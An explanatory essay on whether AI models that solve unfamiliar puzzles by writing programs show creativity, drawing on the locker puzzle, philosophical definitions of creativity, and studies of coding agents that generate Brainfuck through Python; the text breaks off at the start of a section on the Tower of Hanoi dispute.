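# Does solving a novel puzzle by writing a program show creativity in an AI model?

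## What the question asks and what would answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve an unfamiliar puzzle by writing a computer program that outputs the answer when run. When researchers asked for programs in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, some coding agents wrote Python programs that printed the Brainfuck code. Programmers call this technique metaprogramming.

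Researchers disagree about what it shows when an AI model solves a novel puzzle by writing a program. A correct answer could come from a memorized solution, a textbook method applied to new material, a search through millions of possibilities, or an idea new to the model. Most people would readily call the new idea creative but hesitate over the rest.

### How a model comes to run a program

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems.

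A program is text, so a model can write one the way it writes an email. To run the program, other software has to extract the code from the model's output, pass it to an interpreter (the software that executes code) and copy whatever the interpreter prints back into the model's input. The model then continues writing. If the interpreter printed an error message, the model usually writes a corrected program next.

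An agent is a model that works in a loop, running code, reading the output and trying again. Delegation means having a program carry out the steps that lead to the answer. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. The people who build the harness can put a good deal of strategy into it, which affects who should get credit for the solution. For example, a prompt such as "write a script that tries every case" turns an open problem into a programming exercise.

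### One puzzle, three versions

A classic school puzzle shows how differently people can reach the same answer. A hallway has 100 closed lockers, and 100 people walk down it one after another. Person 1 toggles every locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. Person 2 toggles every second locker, person 3 every third, and so on up to person 100. How many lockers are open at the end?

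The answer is ten, and a web page titled *Open lockers* sets out a proof. Person k touches locker n only if k divides n, so locker n changes state once for each of its divisors. Divisors come in pairs (for 12, they are 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4), so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Squares are the exception because one divisor pairs with itself, as 6 does in 36, so their lockers change an odd number of times and end up open. There are ten squares up to 100. Since the puzzle and its answer are easy to find online, a model can write "10" without working it out. This is recall, which means producing an answer or program that was in the training data, or nearly so.

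Now suppose that only the odd-numbered people walk. A model that recalls the famous answer still gives 10, but the right answer is 17. A model that can run code can find it with about six lines: a list of 100 closed lockers, a loop over the odd numbers, an inner loop that toggles the multiples of each, and a count. None of those lines depends on understanding divisors. Simulation is a known technique, meaning a well-documented general method that almost certainly appeared in the model's training data. *The Locker Problem* (Torrence, 2006) applied it to extensions of this puzzle.

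Finally, keep the odd-numbered walkers but raise the number of lockers, and of people, to 10^30. A computer that handled a billion lockers per second would need about 30 trillion years to look at each door once. The solver has to find some structure. Locker n now changes state once for each *odd* divisor of n. Write n as 2^a × m, where m is odd. The odd divisors of n are exactly the divisors of m, and m has an odd number of divisors only if it is a square. If a is even, n is then a square itself; if a is odd, n is twice a square. So the open lockers are the squares and twice squares, and the number of them up to N is

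⌊√N⌋ + ⌊√(N/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 100 this gives 10 + 7 = 17. For N = 10^30 it gives 1,707,106,781,186,547.

An observation about a puzzle's structure is an insight if it removes most of the search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) contrasts insight problems, where the solver often has to change how they see the problem's structure, with problems that can be solved from memory or by applying a method mechanically. Here the solver goes from thinking about a hallway to thinking about the factors of a number.

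A solver could also get the same number more easily, by guessing the pattern from small cases. Simulations with 100, 10^4, 10^6 and 10^8 lockers give counts of 17, 170, 1707 and 17071, and someone who recognizes the digits of 1 + 1/√2 can write down the answer for 10^30 at once. A solver could also print the open lockers (1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 16, 18 and so on) and look them up in OEIS, a public online catalogue of number sequences, where *Squares and twice squares* begins with those numbers. Guessing from small cases is respectable mathematics. The Math Doctors, who answer students' questions online, call their plan for the original puzzle "Play, Pattern, Prove". But a model that skipped the proof would print the same sixteen digits as one that had found it.

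### What "creative" means

Psychologists mostly use the standard definition, under which a creative product is both new and valuable. For a puzzle with one right answer, value is easy to settle, so most of the argument is about novelty. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose combining scores for the two requirements in a weighted geometric mean. This multiplies the scores, so a product with zero originality gets a total of zero, however useful it is. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, uses three criteria from patent practice, where an invention must also be non-obvious to someone skilled in the field. The six-line locker simulation would fail that requirement, since any programmer would think of it.

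Most later writers use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction about whom a creative idea must be new to. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea psychologically creative if it is valuable and new to the person who had it, and historically creative if, in addition, nobody had ever had it before. Her example in a shorter essay is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for the comparison even though Shakespeare made it first.

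Psychological novelty is unusually hard to establish for language models, because their training data covers so much of what people have written. Historical novelty can be easier to check, and it establishes psychological novelty too, since an idea that nobody has had before cannot have been in the training data.

Boden also distinguishes three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules always allowed, such as a new sonnet or a new molecule of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which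 opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurry, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Writing the locker simulation explores a very familiar space. Seeing the lockers as numbers with divisors is a more interesting combination, but it doesn't transform mathematics.

A defender of the models could object that if recombining known methods is not creative, hardly any human work is either. Boden herself says that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration. Even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, she says, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rarer moments of transformation had opened. She also repeats a warning from Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, against the "superhuman human fallacy" of declaring that AI has failed because it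 cannot match the heights of human achievement, which most people cannot match either.

The usual reply is that a computer can combine stored ideas forever, but valuable combinations are hard to find. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, says that combining ideas creatively is unlike shaking marbles in a bag, because an intelligible link must make the pair worth keeping. So a new use of old methods can deserve credit, and how much depends on how hard the right pairing was to find. Pairing the lockers with a toggling loop takes almost no searching, because the puzzle's wording already describes the loop. Pairing them with the factorization of integers takes more, at least for a solver who has never seen it done. The objection therefore counts against demanding a brand-new technique, but it does not make every successful use of an old one creative.

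Many philosophers would add conditions on how the product came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several: that the creator did not copy it, that the creator did not foresee it in full, and that it came from an agent, meaning a being that acts intentionally and can deserve praise or blame. This is a much stronger sense of "agent" than the one used in software engineering. The encyclopedia suggests that AI systems may still lack agency. No puzzle score could show whether they do, and Boden thinks there is no clear answer to whether a computer could "really" be creative. Experiments can, however, investigate whether a model copied its answer and how mechanical its procedure was.

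### Four questions about a solved puzzle

In any particular case, the matters that experiments can reach come down to four questions:

1. Was the answer, or a program that produces it, already available to the model?
2. Was the technique a known one?
3. Who supplied the strategy: the model, the prompt or the harness?
4. How much of the work was search by the computer?

Availability is mostly a problem of contamination, which occurs when test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Evaluators often try to avoid it by altering a familiar puzzle, but altered versions get published too. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, has published an extension of the locker problem in which only some of the people walk and the solver must work out which ones. OEIS's *Numbers with an odd number of square divisors* covers the version in which only the square-numbered students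 walk. A model that answers 17 for the version with odd-numbered walkers has probably run a simulation or reasoned through one, but the answer may have been in its training data.

It is hard to establish whether a technique was already known. A technique is new if it cannot be traced to what the solver had met before, and it may be new to the model or new to the world. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, tried to measure historical novelty in programs that models wrote. They compared the techniques in each program with those in 30 correct human solutions to the same problem, and calculated the share that appeared in none of them. In their own illustration, recursion (a procedure that calls itself) counts as novel, although introductory programming courses teach it. The score therefore measures whether a technique is unusual among the sampled solutions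 to that problem, not whether it is new to the model or to the world.

*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which problem solving is creative only if the agent's initial concepts are not enough to reach the goal and it has to discover new ones. In the paper's example, a robot must leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something holds down a switch. The robot's listed actions are moving around and pushing a box onto empty floor, so to succeed it must discover that it can push the box onto the switch. That action is clearly new because it is not on the list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so the definition, though clear, is difficult to apply to one.

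Whether a model deserves credit may depend on who supplied the strategy. Boden says we might withhold credit from the twelve-year-old in her story if an adult had been talking around the topic with the girl, encouraging non-literal ways of speaking and mentioning one or more of the key ideas. The prompt "try small cases and look for a pattern" gives a model much the same help with the 10^30 lockers. The model still has work to do, but whoever wrote the prompt made the most useful decision by choosing the strategy.

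The amount of search matters because a program can solve a puzzle by exhaustive search, or brute force, trying candidates one after another until one meets the conditions. The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that nobody acts creatively by following an exact plan, such as an algorithm, that fixes both the outcome and the means in advance. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, objects that a mechanical search can involve understanding, either of the options and the reasons for testing them or of what would count as success. The philosopher Marta Halina, whose work the Stanford encyclopedia discusses, sees search itself as a source of novelty, since it let AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, evaluate moves beyond those its training favored. Helliwell's point applies well to models that write code. Running a search program is mechanical, but somebody had to decide what to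 search through and how to recognize a solution, and these decisions are most of the difficulty in some puzzles, though they are trivial in the 100-locker puzzle.

### How much a correct answer proves

All four questions are about how the model reached its answer, but an evaluator often sees only the answer. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows why this could be a problem by describing an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is unimaginably long but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for each later sentence, using the conversation so far. For an hour it would converse as sensibly as a person does. Block concludes that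 the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up its replies.

Block argues that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, even though programmers were behind it. The lookup machine is different because some particular programmer thought of every clever pun. He adds the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick the man had read about in a comic book. The games are brilliant but are no evidence of the man's intelligence. A locker simulation falls somewhere between the lookup machine and Block's learning machine. Nobody stored the number 17 in it, but the plan it follows came from whoever wrote it. If a model wrote it, the model gets the credit for the plan, perhaps along with the textbooks in its training data.

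Philosophers still argue about the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, contends that Block's machine is given away by its linguistic behavior, not its inner workings. If so, a good enough examination from the outside could always expose it. The disagreement matters less for testing actual models. Nobody could build Block's full table, and a real model holds at most fragments of one, so an examiner who is free to invent questions can ask ones that the fragments don't cover. A fixed test is more vulnerable because the fragments might happen to include its questions, and then a model that had only stored the answer "10" would score as well as one that had proved it.

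So how much a correct answer proves depends on the question. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. The odds of the first explanation after the result are its odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that known techniques would solve a certain puzzle 90% of the time and a creative solver would solve it 95% of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was being creative should raise that to 10.5%. On a harder puzzle, known techniques work 5% of the time and the creative solver still succeeds 95% of the time. The ratio is now 19, and the same person should move from 10% to 68%. Matching that single result would take about 55 successes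 in a row on the easier puzzle, even if they were independent. A failure on the easier puzzle is more informative than a success, because the creative solver fails 5% of the time and known techniques fail 10% of the time, so a failure halves the odds of creativity.

The hard part with real puzzles is finding out how often known techniques would succeed on their own. One way to estimate this is to run a plain brute-force program on the same problems, without a model.

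In the locker puzzle, the ratio depends on which two explanations are compared. An answer of 17 is strong evidence against recall of the famous solution, which would have produced 10. It barely helps separate simulation from insight, since both give 17. The count for 10^30 lockers does separate them, because direct simulation would never finish. But for that count, the ratio is close to 1 when comparing a solver who reasoned about odd divisors with one who recognized some digits in the output of small runs. To tell those two solvers apart, an evaluator would need more than the answer, such as the log of programs the agent ran or an ablation, which removes one component or permission and measures what is lost. Without an interpreter, a model could no longer generate counts for a million lockers and read off the digits. It could still toggle a few dozen lockers in its written reasoning and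 guess the squares and twice squares from those, so even a correct answer would leave some doubt.

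## Coding agents that write Brainfuck by way of Python

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A Brainfuck program works on a tape, a long row of memory cells that each hold a whole number from 0 to 255. A pointer marks the current cell. The language has eight commands, and the interpreter ignores all other characters.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
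| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell (255 becomes 0) |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell (0 becomes 255) |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `.` | Print the current cell as a character |
| `[` | If the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

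Here is a complete program, which a language model wrote when a prompt asked it to add two integers:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads one character into the first cell and another into the second. The loop then adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second until the second reaches 0. The last two commands return to the first cell and print it.

The addition works, but on the input "5 7" the program prints the letter U. Computers store characters as numbers, and the program added the code for "5" (53) to the code for the space after it (32), which gives 85, the code for U. To print 12, a program would have to skip the space, turn the characters into numbers, and turn the sum back into characters one digit at a time. Brainfuck has no variables or functions to help with this.

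### Easy problems in rare languages

The faulty program comes from *EsoLang-Bench*, for which Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages. People design such languages as jokes or challenges rather than for practical use. The problems range from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Besides Brainfuck, the languages are Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid of characters that the interpreter moves through in four directions; Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count; Shakespeare, where programs look like plays; and Unlambda, which has functions but no variables.

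The benchmark relies on these languages being rare. In May 2026, GitHub, the largest public host of code, listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python and 2,028 under Brainfuck. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train models on languages that nobody uses at work.

Five models were tested. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 xhigh (an OpenAI model at its highest reasoning setting) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. The best result in the esoteric languages came from GPT-5.4 xhigh, which solved 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. The same model's best score in Brainfuck was 5 out of 80. No model solved a problem outside the 20 easiest in any esoteric language.

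Sharma and Chopra also put three solved examples in the prompt. They report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the individual scores they publish give an average gain of only about 0.3 points. It is unclear whether the examples gave away solutions. According to the appendix, they were problems from the benchmark, and the three for Brainfuck included adding two integers. A model could apparently have passed three problems by copying, yet GPT-5.4 xhigh solved only two Brainfuck problems with the examples in its prompt. But elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra say that the examples gave away no solutions. Until they explain the discrepancy, the small gain is weak evidence about how well models learn from examples.

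The March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded from low scores like these that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The latest version of the paper, from May, more cautiously presents the benchmark as a measure of how well models generalize to unfamiliar languages.

### Rare or just hard?

Esoteric languages are rare, but they are also hard to use by design. In a social media post, jaseg (2026) objected that Sharma and Chopra never checked how much harder the problems become for people. Many programmers who can add two integers in Python would struggle to do it in Brainfuck, and nobody would conclude that they had just memorized Python.

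Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline, though one of them wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. This shows that those problems can be solved from the documentation, but not how hard they are.

They answer the objection by arguing that difficulty alone does not reduce leading models' scores to single digits. They note that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing results in mathematics and algorithms. Models also do well in less common practical languages such as Rust. In a test of recognizing convex functions, scores fell gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, from about 1.0 at depth 2 to about 0.2 at depth 100. Scores in the esoteric languages, by contrast, dropped straight to zero after the easiest problems.

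Most of this evidence doesn't address the objection. A model that can prove olympiad theorems may still lose its place among two thousand plus and minus signs, as a mathematician might. Rust is rarer than Python, but it has variables and functions, so good scores in Rust don't show that Brainfuck would be manageable if it were common. Sharma and Chopra themselves say the deliberately exotic syntax causes more difficulty than the shortage of training data.

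A rare language designed for everyday work is a better test of how rarity affects a model. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) uses Cangjie, a recent general-purpose language from Huawei, and keeps the tasks basic so that they mostly test whether a model can learn the language. Agents that explored the documentation and ran code to check their guesses did better on these tasks than models given extra training or automatically retrieved documentation.

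### Six agents with a computer

In EsoLang-Bench, the models could only write programs and read feedback. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (June 2026) gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents that could use a computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, ran in the company's Claude Code harness. GPT-5.4 xhigh and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ran in OpenCode. The researchers dropped the language Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

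Each agent worked through one language's problems in a fixed order during a single long session, and it kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run shell commands and test its programs on an interpreter without limit. It could submit up to three solutions per problem, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all six hidden tests. After a failure, the agent learned how many tests it had passed but not what the tests were. The Brainfuck prompt explained the language and listed common pitfalls, but it didn't suggest writing a program to generate the Brainfuck code.

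The table gives the number of problems that each agent solved, out of 80 per language.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
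| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

Across three sessions, no score varied by more than two problems, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most two fewer problems per language when the researchers moved them to OpenCode. The Kimi row is less certain because the appendix lists the model's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier Kimi model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, the same six models score within seven points of each other.

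GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most 5 Brainfuck problems without tools in the earlier benchmark and 79 as an agent, so its low score was a poor measure of what it could do with Brainfuck. But access to an interpreter doesn't explain the whole difference. The March project page for *EsoLang-Bench* included a test in which Codex could also run its programs but solved only 11 Brainfuck problems (13.8%). The model, the prompt or the number of attempts must also have mattered.

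The table is also evidence against rarity as the main explanation for low scores. GitHub has about 16 times as many Brainfuck projects as Whitespace projects, and 180 times as many as Shakespeare projects. Yet all six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, and all except Kimi also did better in Shakespeare. This is probably because Whitespace and Shakespeare have commands that read and print whole numbers, so their users can skip the work that the eleven-character program failed to do.

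### What the generator keeps track of

In the logs, the strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing a Python program, or generator, that printed the Brainfuck. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, and the longest had 115 characters. The fourth problem, E04, is to add two integers. Opus submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a program of 24,500 bytes, which passed all six tests.

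The longer program was easier to get right because much of what a Brainfuck programmer has to know does not appear in the code.

The most basic example is the position of the pointer. The command `>` means "one cell to the right of wherever the pointer is now", so to know which cell a command affects, a person has to follow every move since the program began. A generator can store the position in a variable. This Python function, a simplified version of one that GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote, moves the pointer to any cell:

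```
def move_to(self, cell):
    delta = cell - self.ptr
    self.code += ">" * delta if delta > 0 else "<" * -delta
    self.ptr = cell
```

If the pointer is at cell 3 and the generator calls `move_to(7)`, the function prints `>>>>` and records the new position. With a list of names for the cells, the author can write `move_to(carry)` without counting arrows. If the author later adds a cell in the middle of the tape, they can change one line and print the program again, whereas in hand-written Brainfuck they would have to fix every run of arrows that crosses the new cell.

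Copying a number is another source of mistakes. Brainfuck can only move a number by counting one cell down while counting another up, which destroys the original. The usual trick is to count up two cells at once and then use one of them to restore the original:

```
[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]
```

This copies the current cell into the next one, but it works only if the next two cells start at 0, and it leaves the pointer two cells to the right of where it started. Someone writing the program by hand has to remember these facts, whereas a generator's `copy` function can clear those two cells first and update the recorded pointer position afterward.

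Brainfuck has loops but no "if", so a programmer has to build conditions from loops. To run code once if a condition holds, the programmer puts a 1 in a spare cell when it holds, starts a loop on that cell and resets the cell to 0 before the loop ends. The pointer has to be back on that cell at the closing bracket, wherever the code in between moved it. A generator can wrap any piece of code in this pattern automatically.

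Finally, a cell cannot hold a number above 255, and E04's tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25. Opus's library therefore stored each number as a row of decimal digits, one per cell, with another cell for the sign. Addition then works digit by digit with a carry, and subtracting, comparing and printing need separate routines. In Brainfuck, the author must repeat each routine's long string of symbols, with different arrow counts, wherever it is needed, whereas a Python function for the routine can be tested once and reused. Opus used the library for the rest of the session, starting with a multiplication program of 27,631 bytes.

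Sharma and colleagues give a second account of E04, from a session with looser rules in which the agent could skip problems and come back to them. This time Opus turned to Python as soon as it saw the problem, rather than after a hand-written program had failed. It wrote, "Let me write a Python BF generator to handle this and future problems." Its first generator stored each number in a single cell and passed two of the six tests. Such a program should pass exactly two, because only two of the tests that Sharma and Chopra published for the problem, 5 + 7 and 0 + 0, have no negative numbers and no total above 255. Opus identified both faults, switched to storing numbers as rows of digits, and passed with a program that was again 24,500 bytes long.

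The final program is the same size in both accounts, so they may describe the same session, in which case one of them is wrong about the failed attempt. This matters for the question of creativity because an agent that starts with Brainfuck and changes its approach after a failure seems to have worked something out along the way, while one that turns to a generator immediately looks more like a programmer who already knew what to do.

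### Changing what the agents could use

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by telling the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly and taking away the tools for running generators. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped by tens of percentage points. In a separate Brainfuck session, Opus solved 13 extra-hard problems, all with generators.

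The researchers enforced the ban on generators by removing the agents' access to bash, the shell through which they ran commands. This also stopped the agents from writing scripts to test their programs, which may explain some of the drop. Leaving the shell in place and rejecting only generated programs would have given a cleaner comparison, although it would have been harder to enforce.

The benchmark has only 20 easy problems per language, so an agent that solved 29 under the ban must have solved at least nine harder ones without a generator. In EsoLang-Bench, no model solved any of the harder problems. Direct practice with an interpreter evidently helped a good deal, even without metaprogramming.

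Sharma and colleagues give two accounts of Whitespace that seem to contradict each other. On their project page, they say that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents could already solve problems in those languages without a generator. In the paper's appendix, they say that Whitespace programs must come from a generator, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt invisible code. They also describe an 84-line Whitespace generator that the agent built before it attempted the first problem.

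In another experiment, the agents wrote their Brainfuck generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python. Opus solved 64 problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79, 77 and 79, respectively. If the agents had been reproducing a particular Python library from their training data, switching languages should have lowered their scores more. But models are good at translating code, so this result makes only word-for-word recall less likely.

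The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents in two ways. In some sessions, they added written advice to the prompt, based mainly on Opus's reasoning. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as rows of digits with a sign, build reusable routines, and test them on negative and very large numbers. In other sessions, they added both this advice and a folder of working helper code, which contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

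| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice described the generator in enough detail for a competent programmer to build it, but no agent gained more than four problems from the advice alone. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 to 64 on Brainfuck and matched Opus. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middling agents lacked the ability to build the generator, rather than the idea of building it. Haiku 4.5 could not make use of the library.

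This conclusion is well supported for Brainfuck, where the library contained a class for building programs and routines for decimal arithmetic and printing. For Befunge-98, the library contained only a simulator that Opus had written to check its programs. The simulator is a simple executable world model, which is a program an agent writes to predict how its environment will respond to each action. With this library, GPT-5.4 mini solved 49 more problems than with the advice alone, although it already had unlimited use of a Befunge-98 interpreter. It is unclear why adding the simulator helped so much, but the gain can't have come from a ready-made generator.

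The researchers also limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 interpreter calls per problem. Opus solved considerably more problems as the limit rose, and with unlimited calls it solved 64 problems in each language. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98, where it reached 64, but not in Brainfuck, where it solved only 12 even with unlimited calls. Haiku stayed at about 4 in each. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so its better results did not come from writing more.

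These figures help show how much of the success came from search. In the Brainfuck session with a limit of 30 calls, Opus most often had a working program within three calls, and none of its solutions took more than 19. The number of trials may be higher, because an agent could get around the limit by writing its own interpreter, as Opus did for Befunge-98. But there are 8^24,500 strings of Brainfuck commands as long as the E04 solution, far too many to search exhaustively, so the agents must have known fairly well what they were building before they ran it.

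### A new strategy or a textbook one?

Sharma and colleagues see the results as evidence that strong agents adapt to a new language by building a working model of it, not just by retrieving familiar patterns. The agents wrote generators without being told to. They fixed faults in the generators instead of patching the Brainfuck, and they kept useful parts for later problems. To find the least common multiple of two numbers, for instance, Opus planned to reuse the multiplication and greatest-common-divisor routines it had built earlier in the session.

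A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agents were creative. Writing code that writes code is one of the oldest techniques in computing. Every compiler does it, and hobbyists have published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck. The prompt already contained the Brainfuck patterns for moving and copying numbers, and advice to keep a written map of the cells. The problems were standard exercises that leading models solve perfectly in Python. So the agents had to combine a familiar method, familiar problems and a summary of the language.

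The sceptic is right that metaprogramming is not a new technique, and it is very unlikely to have been new to these models. In Whitespace, the agent wrote its generator before it had seen any program fail, so it did not need a setback to think of the method. For E04, Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote similar generators, each with a Python class named `BF` that tracks the pointer, assigns cells and prints code as it goes. This may be the natural design for the job, but one would also expect it from two models that had learned from the same public code.

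In the experiment with written advice, a prompt that suggested writing a generator didn't help the weaker agents. It should have helped if thinking of the idea were the hard part. The high scores therefore came mostly from the engineering, and little from the choice to use metaprogramming. The sceptic's argument is weaker when applied to the engineering, because someone can know that compilers exist without knowing how to print a signed decimal number in Brainfuck.

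Some of the engineering involved real choices. In one problem, the program must check whether one string is a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The textbook trick is to write the first string twice in a row and look for the second one inside it. Opus recalled the trick but noted that searching for a string would be hard to build in Brainfuck, and decided to try each rotation in turn and compare. This method is cruder and even more familiar, so it is not a new technique. But Opus had to judge which method suited Brainfuck, and that is better evidence of flexible thinking than its use of a generator. The researchers picked this transcript to illustrate such behavior, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this.

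How much the agents recalled is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues cannot inspect the training data of closed models, and they say they do not claim the tasks were new to those models. They checked public Brainfuck code for overlap with a sample of 20 problem statements, but not with the generators that the agents wrote. Comparing Opus's library with published Brainfuck generators would take little work and give better evidence about recall than any of the scores. A close match would suggest that the agent had reproduced someone's design, but a poor match would be weaker evidence against recall, because a model can rewrite code that it remembers.

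### Why a newly invented language would help

Brainfuck has been public since 1993, so no experiment with it can fully rule out recall. Sharma and colleagues suggest creating a new language for future tests. No generator for it could be in the training data, so an agent that built one would have to work out the details from the language's rules. Anthropic has used a similar idea in a hiring test, with puzzles built on small, unusual instruction sets.

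To test whether an agent can design new routines, the new language would have to work differently from Brainfuck, not just look different. If the designers only replaced the eight symbols, an agent could generate ordinary Brainfuck and swap the characters at the end. A language with different memory rules, or without an easy way to copy a number, would force the agent to design new routines.

Invented languages could also help settle whether the esoteric languages are hard because they are rare or because they are awkward. Researchers could write two new languages, one comfortable to use and one awkward. Models would have seen neither, so a difference in scores would reflect how hard the languages are to use. Sharma and Chopra propose the opposite experiment, which would keep the difficulty of a synthetic mini-language fixed and vary how much of it appears in the training data. That would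 isolate the effect of familiarity, but only someone who trains models could run it.

Even with a perfect invented language, an agent that wrote a generator might already have known the idea of a generator, because the idea applies to every language. Evaluators could rule out only that the agent had recalled a generator for that particular language. The control would therefore help to separate recall from the use of a known technique. Testing whether an agent can find a new technique would require a problem that no known technique solves.

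Keeping the language secret would be hard. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study that tested models on invented language-like rules, reports that ChatGPT seemed to remember fragments of the project weeks after the pilot. Researchers who develop a language by trying it out on commercial models may reveal it before the real test begins. It would be safest to generate new rules for each round of testing, which the study suggests should not be difficult.

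Repeating the original experiment will also become less informative with time. Sharma and colleagues took their tests from the public EsoLang-Bench dataset, which includes all the test cases, though they describe the tests as private. This probably did not affect Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, since both were out by early March 2026, around the time the benchmark appeared. Later models may well have been trained on the tests and on the June paper's description of the winning strategy. Sharma and Chopra promised a first update for November 1, 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and a rerun of every model. As of early December, no results from it seem to have been published, nor any replication of the agent experiments with newer models.

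## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over letting a model run code

In June 2025, a year before Sharma and colleagues banned metaprogramming in some of their Brainfuck sessions, a paper from Apple started an argument about whether a test of reasoning should let a model run code. Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that many programming students solve in their first year.

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on one peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.

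### A short program with a long output

The standard solution is recursive. To move N disks, move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. In Python, this takes six lines:

```
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)

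solve(10, 0, 2, 1)
```

Each line of output gives a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to.

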